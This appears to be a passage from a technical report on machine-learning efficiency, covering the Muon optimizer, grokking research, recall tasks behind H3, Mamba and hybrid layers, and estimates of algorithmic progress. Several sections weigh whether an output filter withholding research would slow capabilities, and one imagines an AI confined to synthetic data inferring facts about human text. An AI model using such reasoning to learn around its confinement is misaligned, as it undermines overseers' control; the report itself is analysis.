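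Qi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Delving into Muon and Beyond*, found no advantage for Muon over Adam in a model with 124 million weights. With each optimizer tuned separately, Adam reached a loss of 2.871 and Muon 2.887. Their comparison left out weight decay, which Moonshot had found important in long runs, so it may be unfair to Muon. Wang and colleagues measured a loss of 3.565 with Muon and 3.924 with Adam after 10,000 steps in a model of about the same size. Such a large gap in a short run is hard to reconcile with the careful comparisons, and is probably due in part to the settings of the Adam baseline.

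If the decline that Wen and colleagues measured continued, Muon would have almost no advantage in the largest models, but extrapolating from models of about a billion weights is risky. Benchmark studies also find that the advantage depends strongly on the batch size. Developers with much larger budgets have chosen Muon anyway. Moonshot used a modified version to train Kimi K2, which has about one trillion weights and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Zhipu AI used Muon for GLM-4.5, which has 355 billion weights. *Muon is Not That Special* (Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues, 2026) also cites DeepSeek-V4 as a success for this family of optimizers. The leading American companies rarely disclose which optimizer they use.

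Adoption at this scale is evidence that Muon has some benefit, since these companies can afford to test alternatives, but it isn't evidence that the benefit is twofold. Muon also brought new problems. During the development of Kimi K2, attention scores grew out of control, and Moonshot had to add a step that shrinks the query and key weights whenever the scores pass a limit.

### Competing explanations of Muon

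In 2026, Shumaylov and colleagues looked for the best way to reshape the singular values. They built a family of optimizers called Freon, which replaces each singular value s with s^(1−2c). Setting c to 0 gives plain gradient descent, and setting it to ½ gives Muon. Values of c above ½ reverse the order, so the weakest directions get the largest steps. They also built a deliberately absurd optimizer, Kaon, which replaces the singular values with random numbers. The table applies these rules to the earlier example, before multiplying by the learning rate.

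| Update | Strong direction | Weak direction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 10 | 0.1 |
| Square root of each value | 3.16 | 0.32 |
| Muon | 1 | 1 |
| Freon with c = ¾ | 0.32 | 3.16 |
| Kaon | random | random |

On language models about the size of the smallest GPT-2, Kaon and the reversed versions of Freon did about as well as Muon. The kind of steepest-descent rule used to justify Muon could not produce either of them, because it never gives a weaker direction a larger step than a stronger one. Deleting the largest singular values worked better than plain gradient descent but not as well as Muon.

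Shumaylov and colleagues propose that orthogonal updates work well because their best step size is predictable. In a simplified model that they could analyse exactly, gradient descent reduced the loss more than an orthogonal update when both used the best possible step size every time. But the best step size for gradient descent fluctuated too much for any practical schedule to follow, while the orthogonal update's stayed nearly constant. They acknowledge that their quantities can be measured only after the fact and that they tested only one kind of language model.

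Wang and colleagues attribute Muon's advantage over Adam to how it learns rare facts. Suppose a layer has to store two facts, that Paris is the capital of France and that Rome is the capital of Italy, and the first appears 100 times as often in the training text. If the two facts use separate directions, their singular values in the gradient differ by a factor of 100, as in the example above. Muon learns both at the same rate. In experiments, Muon did better than Adam on rare facts, while both did well on common ones. Using Muon only for the parts of the network thought to store facts gave a loss of 3.586, close to the 3.565 from using it for all hidden matrices. Using it only for the query and key weights gave 3.893, hardly better than Adam. Small networks also seem to grok sooner with Muon.

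This account may be compatible with Kaon's success. Random values don't favour common facts, so over many steps a rare fact would get about as much total movement as a common one. If so, the exact values matter little as long as the strong directions don't dominate.

Other research suggests that complete flattening goes too far. *Muon^p* (2026) argues for keeping some of the information in the singular values. Qi and colleagues found that taking the fourth root of each value, instead of setting them all to 1, lowered the loss from 2.887 to 2.876. They suggest that Muon amplifies weak directions that are mostly noise. *When Is Muon Optimal?* (2026) shows in an idealized model that exact flattening is the best choice only under delicate conditions, though the paper does not treat this as a fault in the optimizer.

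*Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (Chen, Li and Liu, 2026) explains the role of weight decay. Each Muon step has a spectral norm of η, and weight decay of strength λ shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ. When the weights reach a spectral norm of 1/λ, the shrinkage equals the largest possible growth, so their norm can't increase any further. Muon with weight decay therefore searches only among networks whose layers can't amplify their inputs by more than a factor of 1/λ.

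### Whether theory deserves the credit for Muon

Muon passes the test of priority because the argument for it came first. Researchers had tried steepest descent under the spectral norm on deep networks in 2015, and Bernstein and Newhouse revived the argument shortly before Muon appeared. Muon also passes the derivation test, since UVᵀ follows from the argument in one line, though the fast formula took separate work. As with batch normalization, passing these tests doesn't make the explanation correct. If Shumaylov and colleagues are right, the theory led researchers to one member of a large family of good optimizers for a reason that has little to do with why those optimizers work.

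The evidence on the counterfactual test is mixed. Adam was the default for about ten years, despite large budgets and many attempts to replace it, so ordinary tuning was not leading developers to Muon. But the theory existed for most of that time, and another group had published a method that made gradients orthogonal in 2022. The missing pieces seem to have been a way to do the calculation that took little compute and a public contest that showed the benefit against a strong baseline.

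Theory can claim more credit for more recent variants. The steepest-descent view did not strictly apply to Muon in practice, because developers use Adam for the embedding and other weights outside the hidden matrices. *An Exploration of Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent* (Crawshaw, Modi and colleagues, 2025) extended the view to the whole network, which led to a variant called MuonMax. Combined with an adaptive step size, MuonMax matched or beat Muon on models with up to 774 million weights and worked over a much wider range of learning rates. It would therefore save more on tuning than on the final run.

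In *Muown*, Lion, Hübler and colleagues (2026) first studied why the spectral norm of the weights grows throughout training with Muon when there is no weight decay. They split this norm into two factors, the length of the matrix's longest row and how closely the rows line up, and found that only the row length kept growing. Holding the row lengths fixed stopped the growth. They then made the row lengths separate variables that the optimizer controls directly. The new method gave better predictions than Muon and AdamW in models with 124 million to 2.7 billion weights, using almost the same compute per step.

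An output filter that released the spectral-norm argument but withheld Muon would have withheld little, because a competent reader could derive the update from the argument and look up standard ways to calculate it. Yet the argument was public for years without changing how anyone trained large models. Developers switched after they saw timed comparisons and Moonshot's scaling curves, so withholding those measurements might have delayed Muon more than withholding the theory. The delay would still have been short, because the contest that first showed the benefit used a model small enough to train in minutes on eight chips.

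## Grokking and other findings from synthetic tasks

An AI without human models would experiment mostly on problems that a program can generate, such as modular addition or recalling a stored pair. People have already done two kinds of research on such problems. Studies of grokking have produced detailed explanations and several ways to speed up training on toy problems, but none of these methods appears to have become standard for large models. Recall tasks have had more practical effect, because engineers used them to design new layers whose descendants are now part of large language models.

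### The modular arithmetic experiment

Grokking is a network's jump from memorizing its training examples to generalizing, long after it fits them perfectly. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, discovered it in small transformers that learned arithmetic tables. In one experiment, the network had to divide one number by another modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96 as hours do on a clock. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. The network trained on half of the possible equations and was tested on the other half.

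The network got nearly all the training equations right in fewer than 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the half held out for testing stayed close to chance until about 100,000 steps and became nearly perfect only after close to a million. An engineer who ended training when test accuracy stopped improving would have concluded that the network could only memorize.

The delay depends on the amount of data. In a task about combining permutations, when 25 to 30 percent of the equations were available for training, removing one percentage point increased the training time by 40 to 50 percent. With much more data, accuracy on the training and test equations rose together. Weight decay helped more than anything else Power and colleagues tried, more than halving the data needed compared with most of the alternatives. They had left it out of the million-step run to show how late generalization can come.

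### What the network learns

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a network solves modular addition. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The transformer generalized after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

The network had turned addition into rotation. It represents a number a by the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency, and does the same for b. It then combines the two angles and gives each candidate answer c a score of

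cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

For the right answer, the angle is a whole number of turns and the score is 1. A wrong answer can score nearly as high at a single frequency, so the network adds up the scores from several. The one that Nanda and colleagues studied used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If a is 100 and b is 20, the right answer is 7, which scores 1 at all five frequencies and gets a total of 5. The answer 8 scores 0.71 at frequency 14 but is negative at the other four, and its total is about −2. (This example weights the frequencies equally, which the real network does only roughly.)

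When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies, the network's accuracy fell to chance, but it improved slightly when they removed all the others. Few trained networks have been explained this completely.

They also used it to follow the circuit's growth during training. The network first memorized its examples, then gradually built the rotation method. Finally, weight decay removed the memorized answers. Test accuracy jumped only in this last phase, when the general rotation method was already in place. The network did not grok without weight decay or a similar restriction.

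This could be useful for safety, because a measurement inside a network might reveal a new ability before it affects behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, describes a similar sequence in language models, where attention patterns that track syntax formed before scores on a grammar test improved.

### Why generalization comes late

*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) explained the delay by the weight norm, a measure of the overall size of the weights. Plotted against this norm, the training loss was roughly L-shaped, staying low at every size above some minimum, while the test loss was U-shaped and low only at moderate sizes. A network with large weights can therefore fit its training examples without generalizing, until weight decay slowly shrinks the weights to a moderate size.

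If weight decay λ were the only influence on the norm, each step would shrink the norm by a fraction ηλ, where η is the learning rate. The time to shrink from a starting norm w₀ to a target w would be

t = ln(w₀/w) / (ηλ)

Nanda and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. With these settings, the weight norm would halve about every 690 steps. Doubling the weight decay would halve the delay. Liu and colleagues used their account to produce grokking on images, text and molecules, and to eliminate it in arithmetic.

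Researchers still disagree about whether the weight norm causes the delay. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) argues that it does but describes the earlier evidence as purely observational. It also cites experiments in which networks grokked without weight decay while their norm was rising.

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found a different obstacle. Once a network gets every training example right, it can lower its loss further by scaling up all its output scores by the same factor, which makes it more confident without changing its answers. In their experiments, training soon mostly scaled up the scores in this way, and rounding errors eventually stopped training.

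Suppose the correct answer's score is ahead of all the others combined by a margin m. The network gives the correct answer a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−m)), and the gradient for its score is that probability minus 1. When m is 17, e^(−m) is about 0.00000004. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds 1 plus such a small number to 1, so the computed probability is exactly 1 and the gradient is exactly zero. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse, after the softmax function that turns scores into probabilities. Preventing it was enough to make networks grok without weight decay, even while their weight norm grew substantially.

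### Grokfast

Lee, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Grokfast*, treated the gradient of each weight as a signal that changes over time. They guessed that its fast changes lead to memorization and its slow changes to generalization, so they amplified the slow part:

g(new) = g + λ × (average of the last w gradients)

Here λ is the strength of the amplification and is unrelated to weight decay. On multiplication modulo 97, ordinary training took 39,890 steps to reach 95 percent test accuracy. With λ = 5 and an average over 100 gradients, it took 2,940 steps, or 13.6 times fewer. Adding weight decay increased the speedup to about 50-fold. This figure is better known, but its baseline used neither amplification nor weight decay. Each step also took 2.4 times as long, so training was only about 20 times faster in elapsed time. A later version with a running average needed much less memory.

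Lee and colleagues also sped up learning on handwritten digits, molecules and film reviews, but in setups chosen to produce grokking. For the film reviews, they started with unusually large weights. Later work found that Grokfast is sensitive to its settings. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) combined Grokfast at its standard strength with another way of shortening the delay, and all ten runs failed to generalize. At a lower strength, half the runs generalized, with no extra speedup.

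A related idea did help ordinary language models. *The AdEMAMix Optimizer* (Pagliardini, Ablin and Grangier, 2024) added a second, much slower average of past gradients to Adam. Adam's usual average gives half its weight to about the last six gradients, while the slower one gives half to nearly 7,000. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way on 101 billion tokens did about as well as one trained with AdamW on 197 billion, a compute-equivalent gain of nearly 2.

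Grokfast deserves little credit for this gain. Pagliardini and colleagues mention it as related work, but they started from the observation that a single average can't both respond quickly to new gradients and retain information from old ones. They rejected applying one average on top of another, as happens when Grokfast is used with Adam, because this weakens the influence of recent gradients.

### Fixes for softmax collapse

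Prieto and colleagues tested two remedies. StableMax replaces the exponential function in softmax with one that grows much more slowly. The other, called ⊥Grad, removes the part of the gradient that points along the current weights:

g(new) = g − (θ·g / θ·θ) θ

where θ stands for the weights. The network can then no longer lower its loss just by making all its weights larger. On subtraction modulo 113, plain gradient descent with this change got every test example right within 400 steps. There is no speedup factor to report, because the same network without the change or weight decay did not generalize at all.

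They also tried both methods on ordinary tasks, including one pass through a collection of Wikipedia articles with a small GPT-2 model.

| Task | Standard training | StableMax | ⊥Grad |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small images) | 59.98% | 60.63% | 62.69% |
| ImageNet (larger images) | 69.33% | 65.87% | 68.95% |
| Wikipedia text, correct token among top five guesses | 60.48% | 51.85% | 59.64% |

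Apart from a modest gain on CIFAR-100, the methods made little difference or did harm. StableMax lost almost nine percentage points on text.

Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, fixed the rounding error itself. Standard software computes the gradient as 1/(1 + e^(−m)) − 1. They rewrote it as −e^(−m)/(1 + e^(−m)), which is mathematically identical but never subtracts two nearly equal numbers. On addition modulo 31, average test accuracy rose from 94 to 100 percent, and spikes in the loss disappeared. Earlier researchers had thought these spikes might help networks generalize.

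This change could spread easily because it leaves the mathematics the same and barely slows training. But Barron and colleagues at Google DeepMind acknowledge that such extreme margins are uncommon in standard large-scale training, so the change is more likely to prevent an occasional fault than to make large models cheaper to train.

### Muon and the length of the delay

*Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking* (Tveit, Remseth and Skogvold, 2025) compares the optimizers Muon and AdamW on small arithmetic and parity tasks. Muon, which gives the directions in a gradient roughly equal strength, reduced the average delay before grokking from 153 passes through the data to 103, a speedup of about 1.5 times.

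In *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking*, Wang (2026) switched off parts of Muon one at a time and found that the equalizing step was responsible for the speedup. On addition modulo 97, a version that kept only equalization needed 1,744 training steps, compared with 2,372 for AdamW. Full Muon was slower than AdamW on subtraction, however, because of a separate rule for scaling its updates. Wang also showed that such comparisons can easily mislead, since a version of Muon with less exact equalization reached 95 percent accuracy soonest, but its accuracy later collapsed in six of eight runs, sometimes to below 40 percent.

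Muon is the only method in this group that is widely used in large models. It did not come from grokking research, since its developers released it months before anyone reported its effect on the grokking delay. Researchers now use grokking mainly to test new optimizers with little compute. For example, *Layerwise LQR for Geometry-Aware Optimization of Deep Networks* (2026) reports that models trained with its method grok in fewer steps on five arithmetic datasets.

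### Why shortening the delay has not made large models cheaper

No published evidence suggests that Grokfast, StableMax or ⊥Grad has become standard in large training runs. Companies keep many details of training secret, so one of them could be using a variant, but the poor results on text are a simpler explanation for the lack of interest.

These methods solve a problem that mostly doesn't arise in pretraining. Grokking happens when a network sees a small dataset thousands of times and fits it perfectly, whereas a language model usually sees most of its text once or a few times, and its loss stays well above zero. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists dataset size, weight decay and the number of passes among the differences between the two settings, and concludes that nobody has shown that the quantitative results on grokking carry over directly to large-scale pretraining.

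Something similar to grokking may still occur within pretraining. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) tested a model's grammar with pairs of correct and incorrect sentences. They grouped the sentences by whether their key phrase had appeared in a particular stretch of the training text. For five grammatical patterns, the model improved later on the unseen phrases than on the seen ones. A method that shortened this delay without hurting the rest of training might have practical value.

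Grokking may also become more relevant as developers run out of new text and train repeatedly on what they have. Power and colleagues noted that their networks could make up for less data by training longer, and suggested looking for the same tradeoff elsewhere. The Wikipedia experiment used a single pass through the data, so it provides little evidence about how ⊥Grad would perform over a hundred passes.

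### From induction heads to H3

Research on recall began with the observation of induction heads in language models. An induction head is a part of a transformer that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that came after it. Researchers at Anthropic described these heads in 2022 and argued that they account for much of a transformer's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

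Attention makes this kind of lookup easy, but it compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the computation. A state-space layer instead carries forward a summary of fixed size, so its computation grows only slightly faster than the length of the text. Before 2022, however, language models built from such layers were much worse than transformers.

Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used two synthetic tasks to find out why. In the induction task, the model reads 30 random tokens and must repeat the one that followed a special marker. In the associative recall task, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then sees "a" again and must answer "2". Two existing state-space designs, S4D and Gated State Spaces (GSS), did badly on the first task and made many mistakes on the second. Fu and colleagues concluded that these designs had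 no way to remember what came after a particular token or to compare tokens.

They built a layer named H3 to provide both:

output = Q × D(S(K) × V)

Q, K and V are three transformed copies of the input, as in attention. S is a state-space component that shifts K by one position, so multiplying the result by V links each token to the one before it. D is a second component that stores the product for the rest of the sequence. Multiplying by Q then retrieves a stored value when the current token matches its key.

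They then trained language models with about 125 million weights on 50 billion tokens of web text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

| Layer | Induction task | Recall task | Perplexity on text | Perplexity with two attention layers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | not reported |
| GSS | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
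| Attention (ordinary transformer) | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | – |

The new layer closed most of the gap with attention, so the synthetic tasks had identified a real weakness. But the hybrids, which combined state-space layers with two attention layers, beat the transformer whichever state-space layer they used. GSS fails both tasks, yet its hybrid came within 0.2 of the H3 hybrid. Two attention layers can apparently handle most of the recall on their own, and engineers could have found this out by trying hybrids, without studying induction heads. Fu and colleagues later scaled their hybrid to 2.7 billion weights and reported that hybrid models could generate text 2.4 times as fast as transformers.

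### Mamba, Zoology and Canon layers

Albert Gu and Tri Dao, one of the developers of H3, used another synthetic task to design *Mamba* (2023). In selective copying, the model must repeat a few symbols scattered at random among filler. A layer that treats every token the same way can copy symbols at fixed positions by counting steps, but it can't tell a symbol from filler. Gu and Dao therefore let the current token control how much the summary changes. In the simplest case,

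h(new) = (1 − g) h(old) + g x

where h is the summary, x is the current token's input and g is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on that token. For filler, g can be close to 0, which leaves the summary unchanged. Adding this kind of selection to an earlier state-space layer raised its accuracy on the task from 18 to 97 percent. Gu and Dao reported that a Mamba model with about 3 billion weights matched transformers twice its size.

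In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) studied what H3 and similar models still lacked. They trained 17 language models with up to 1.4 billion weights and examined the tokens that a model could predict by recalling a pair of words from earlier in the same text. These tokens made up 6.4 percent of the total but accounted for 82 percent of the gap between attention and the alternatives. At about 360 million weights, the attention model had a perplexity of 1.98 on these tokens, while Hyena, one of the alternatives, had 3.83. On all other tokens, the two models were almost equal, at 10.62 and 10.75.

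This was surprising because the rival designs had done perfectly on the older recall task. In that task, each sequence had only one question, always at the same position, and the vocabulary was small. Real text requires several recalls at unpredictable distances, from a vocabulary of many thousands of words. Arora and colleagues created a harder version, multi-query associative recall. They proved that layers with fixed filters need to get wider as the text gets longer, while attention does not. Adding attention only at repeated word pairs closed 97.4 percent of the gap on real text. Their task has since become a common test of new designs. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025), for instance, uses it and describes recall tasks as a relatively cheap way to assess promising architectures.

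Zeyuan Allen-Zhu (2025) carried this approach further in *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.1*, with a set of synthetic tasks for separate skills, such as following a chain of links or storing facts. They led to the Canon layer, which mixes each token's vector h(t) with those of the three tokens before it:

h′(t) = h(t) + w₀h(t) + w₁h(t−1) + w₂h(t−2) + w₃h(t−3)

The layer adds very few weights, but transformers with it could follow chains about twice as long. Allen-Zhu also found that much of Mamba's advantage over simpler designs came from a similar short mixing step that Mamba already included, which goes back to the shift component in H3. In ordinary pretraining of models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, random variation between runs hid many of the differences that the synthetic tasks had made clear.

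### The argument about H3

In 2023, a post on an AI safety forum presented H3 as the first real example of a danger that had been mostly theoretical. Interpretability research, which many people do for safety, had inspired an architecture that could make AI more capable. The post emphasized that processing long text more efficiently would let models take in much more at once.

One commenter accepted that H3 had drawn on interpretability but doubted that this mattered. Other papers had made similar claims, but as far as the commenter knew, none of their ideas had contributed to leading models or kept its advantage as models grew. Extra structure that researchers build into networks usually performs worse than simpler designs with more compute, with a few exceptions such as attention. The commenter conceded that, because so few ideas survive, one that did could have a very large effect.

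That judgment was reasonable in 2023 but no longer fits the evidence. Nvidia's Nemotron-H models combine Mamba layers with a few attention layers, and the Falcon-H1 models run attention and Mamba side by side in every block. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (2025) and the much larger Qwen3.5 (2026) use Gated DeltaNet, a related recurrent layer, for three of every four layers. Moonshot AI adopted the same ratio in Kimi Linear (2025), after testing its new layer on multi-query recall and other synthetic tasks. Attention stores information about every earlier token, so using it in only a quarter of the layers cuts that memory by about 75 percent. This saves a lot of money on long documents and on agents that work for hours.

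None of these models uses H3 itself, and interpretability deserves only part of the credit for them. Arora and colleagues trace associative recall in machine learning back to 1969, so researchers could have tested state-space layers on it without knowing about induction heads. The hybrids also kept attention, even though the new layers were supposed to match its recall. The developers of the strongest American models rarely publish their full designs, so it is uncertain whether those models use such layers. The layers also mainly reduce the cost of running a model, which compute-equivalent gain doesn't measure.

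### Why recall tasks were more useful than grokking

The recall tasks test an ability that a model needs for ordinary text. If a layer can't repeat the symbol that followed a marker in a sequence of 30, training it on trillions of tokens is unlikely to help. Failure on the small task is therefore informative, but success is less so, as the older recall task showed. Grokking experiments mostly measure how long a network takes to recover from memorizing a tiny dataset, and a shorter recovery helps little if a developer's model never memorizes most of its data.

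The recall research also meets the derivation test better. The tasks that older layers failed pointed Fu and colleagues to two missing abilities, and Gu and Dao to a third, although designing a fast layer with each ability still took skill and further experiments. If an output filter had withheld H3 but released the older layers' scores, engineers would have learned from the scores what to fix. Releasing the rotation circuit for modular addition looks much safer, since three years of follow-up work have produced no clear saving on large models.

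An AI confined to synthetic data could have invented H3, but H3's scores of 100 and 99.8 percent would have given it good reason to consider recall solved. Arora and colleagues found the remaining weakness by comparing predictions on human-written text. The confined AI could make the same correction only if people tested its designs on language and reported the results, which would contain some information about what people write.

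## How large the efficiency gains are and where they came from

Most of the gains in training compute described so far are between about 1.1-fold and fourfold. Training methods as a whole improved far more over a similar period. *Algorithmic progress in language models* used the results of hundreds of published models to estimate that training methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Based on their experiments, Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the progress they could account for to the transformer, which did not come from a theory of learning.

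The 22,000-fold estimate is very uncertain. It corresponds to a halving of the compute needed for a given performance roughly every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over ten years, halving every 8.4 months gives a gain of about 20,000-fold, while halving every 14.3 months gives about 340-fold and every 4.5 months about 100 million-fold. It is also hard to separate the effects of better methods and more compute in historical records, because developers usually trained newer methods with more compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite Parker Whitfill's argument that correcting for this might reduce the estimated progress by about a factor of ten.

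### Replacing one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which improvements make up the total. They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component and measure how much worse the model does. They used a transformer with 3.6 million weights and compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all the versions could reach.

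| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalization before each block instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding (rotating each token's vectors by its position) instead of the original encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU (a newer nonlinear function) | 1.17 |
| A simpler form of layer normalization | 1.09 |
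| Choice of learning-rate schedule | less than 1.05 |

Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing LSTMs with transformers, predicts a combined gain of 21.7 times, but the measured gain was 7.9 times. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to testing the value of modern engines by putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine, in which case the test would exaggerate how much modern engines contributed to progress.

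The size of the shortfall depends on the method of measurement. For four changes made to transformers after 2017, multiplying the separate gains predicts a combined gain of 3.55 times. The fitted scaling curves gave only 1.33, while comparing individual training runs gave 2.7. But comparing runs gave an even smaller total gain over LSTMs than the curves did, at 5.9 times. Multiplying the gains reported in separate papers will probably overestimate the combined gain.

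### How the advantage of transformers grows

Improvements of this size could not add up to anything near 22,000, so Gundlach and colleagues tested whether some gains grow with compute. They trained LSTMs with up to about 20 million weights and transformers with up to 29 million, and fitted the same formula to each design:

L = 1.9 + A C^(−α)

L is the loss, C is the training compute, and 1.9 is the estimated minimum loss. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for an early-style transformer without the four later changes, and 0.067 for the LSTM.

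The difference between 0.093 and 0.067 has a large effect. If a transformer with compute C(T) and an LSTM with compute C(L) reach the same loss, then

A(T) C(T)^(−0.093) = A(L) C(L)^(−0.067)

C(L) is therefore proportional to C(T)^(0.093/0.067), or about C(T)^1.39. The gain, C(L)/C(T), grows as C(T)^0.39. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's budget multiplies its advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4.

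At about 10¹⁵ operations, the measured advantage was 7.9-fold. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2017, when the transformer appeared, gives 77-fold, slightly above earlier estimates of 60-fold and of 20- to 50-fold. An improvement whose advantage grows with the compute budget is called scale-dependent. Most of the post-2017 changes seemed to be scale-invariant, meaning they save about the same fraction of compute at every budget.

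### The total at 2023 budgets

Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023, and estimated a total 3,360-fold gain over LSTMs. Because the gains multiply, their logarithms add, so each source's share of the total can be calculated on a log scale.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Logarithm (base 10) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
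| From LSTMs to transformers, with compute divided by the 2020 scaling law | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Correcting the scaling law | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| Other changes, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The largest share of the efficiency gains came from the transformer, and it does not count as capability spillover from deep learning science. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced the transformer because they wanted a translation model that could process all the words of a sentence in parallel, which LSTMs can't do. They judged it by its translation scores and training time, and had no theory predicting that its loss would fall faster with compute than an LSTM's.

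The scaling-law correction's 16% share is uncertain. It depends on developers having followed the 2020 rule, and Gundlach and colleagues say it is unclear whether they did for many models. If developers had divided compute correctly from the start, the transformer would account for both rows, a combined gain of about 1,300-fold, and the total would be the same. The factor of 3.7 also comes from the original Chinchilla constants. Recalculating with the corrected constants gives about 2.4, which would reduce the scaling-law correction's share to about 11% and raise the transformer's to 78%.

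The reconstruction still falls about 6.5-fold short of the 22,000-fold estimate. Better training data might explain the gap, but so might tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens), many small innovations or an error in the exponents. Fogelson, a co-author, has since stressed that they do not claim data must explain it.

A small error in the exponents could change the total gain considerably, because the reconstruction extends the curves far beyond the measured range. The biggest transformers in these experiments used about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, and the reconstruction goes to budgets roughly 60,000 times larger. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured losses at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The transformer and the scaling-law correction still accounted for most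 of the gain.

The LSTM exponent is the less reliable of the two because researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers but have published very little on scaling LSTMs. Better tuning of LSTMs might narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, and they took their twofold gain for mixture-of-experts models from other papers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two newer estimates, 7-fold at 10²² operations and 20-fold at 10²⁰, and both grow with compute.

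### Savings that compute-equivalent gain misses

Compute-equivalent gain leaves out the compute spent on tuning, which matters most for μP. Suppose a developer would otherwise train the full model three times at different learning rates and keep the best one. With μP, the developer could search on a small model using 7% of the compute of one full run, as in the GPT-3 experiment, and then train the large model once. Total compute would fall from 3 full runs to 1.07, an almost threefold saving, even if the final model was no better. In practice, most developers would accept a slightly worse learning rate rather than train the full model three times, so the true saving is smaller and hard to measure.

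The measure also leaves out failed runs, an omission that matters most when judging normalization. If one run in five fails halfway and must restart, the average compute needed per finished model rises by about an eighth. But a method that prevents those failures without changing the loss of successful runs has a compute-equivalent gain of exactly 1. Gundlach and colleagues note that the simpler form of layer normalization and better learning-rate schedules show modest gains in their tests but make training much more reliable.

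The comparison of optimizers has a similar limitation. AdamW's 1.67-fold advantage comes from runs with a batch size of 64, chosen to suit plain gradient descent. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer trained with plain gradient descent when batches were larger than 128. Large training runs use far bigger batches, so a developer at that scale might not get a usable model without something like AdamW. The efficiency gain would then be undefined, even though the practical benefit of using such an optimizer would be enormous.

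### What a small experiment can reveal

Comparing transformers with LSTMs only at 10¹⁵ operations would have underestimated the transformer's advantage at the amounts of compute used in 2023 by a factor of more than a hundred. If the fitted curves held at smaller scales, they would cross at around 10¹³ operations, below which the LSTM would be the better design. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods might hurt performance at small scale and help only in much larger runs.

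Training models of a few sizes and fitting a curve helps, but small differences in the curve's exponent are easy to dismiss. Gundlach and colleagues treat the difference between 0.089 for early transformers and 0.093 for modern ones as negligible. If it were real and persisted, the modern design's advantage would roughly double as compute rose from 10¹⁵ to 10²² operations.

Small tests can also make a method look better than it is. Muon's measured speedup shrank as models grew. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, claims that filtering the training text helps at small budgets and hurts at large ones.

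Even a company with a large budget finds a different efficiency gain depending on whether it compares its old and new methods at last year's budget or this year's. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which one year's improvements raise efficiency 2.5-fold at the old budget and 3.3-fold at a budget three times as large.

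A small gain on a synthetic task is therefore weak evidence that a result is harmless. The networks are often smaller than the ones Gundlach and colleagues trained, and many of the tasks are unsuitable for extrapolation. For example, a network eventually solves modular addition perfectly, so there is no long loss curve whose slope might reveal a growing advantage. A reviewer would have to try the method on language models at several compute budgets, and the largest runs would be both the most informative and the most expensive.

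### Recent progress

Newer estimates of overall progress are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place all the models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

capability = k ln(C) + b

where k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the training methods and data. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With k at 0.168, the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

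The sixfold figure depends heavily on k, which comes from only three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. Two of them imply a gain of four- or fivefold a year, and the third implies twentyfold. The full range is from 1 to 50. The formula also assumes that gains don't depend on scale. If they do, some of the sixfold improvement came from the increase in scale. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the gain between 2023 and 2025 at 16- to 60-fold a year. It tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute, and includes improvements made after pretraining.

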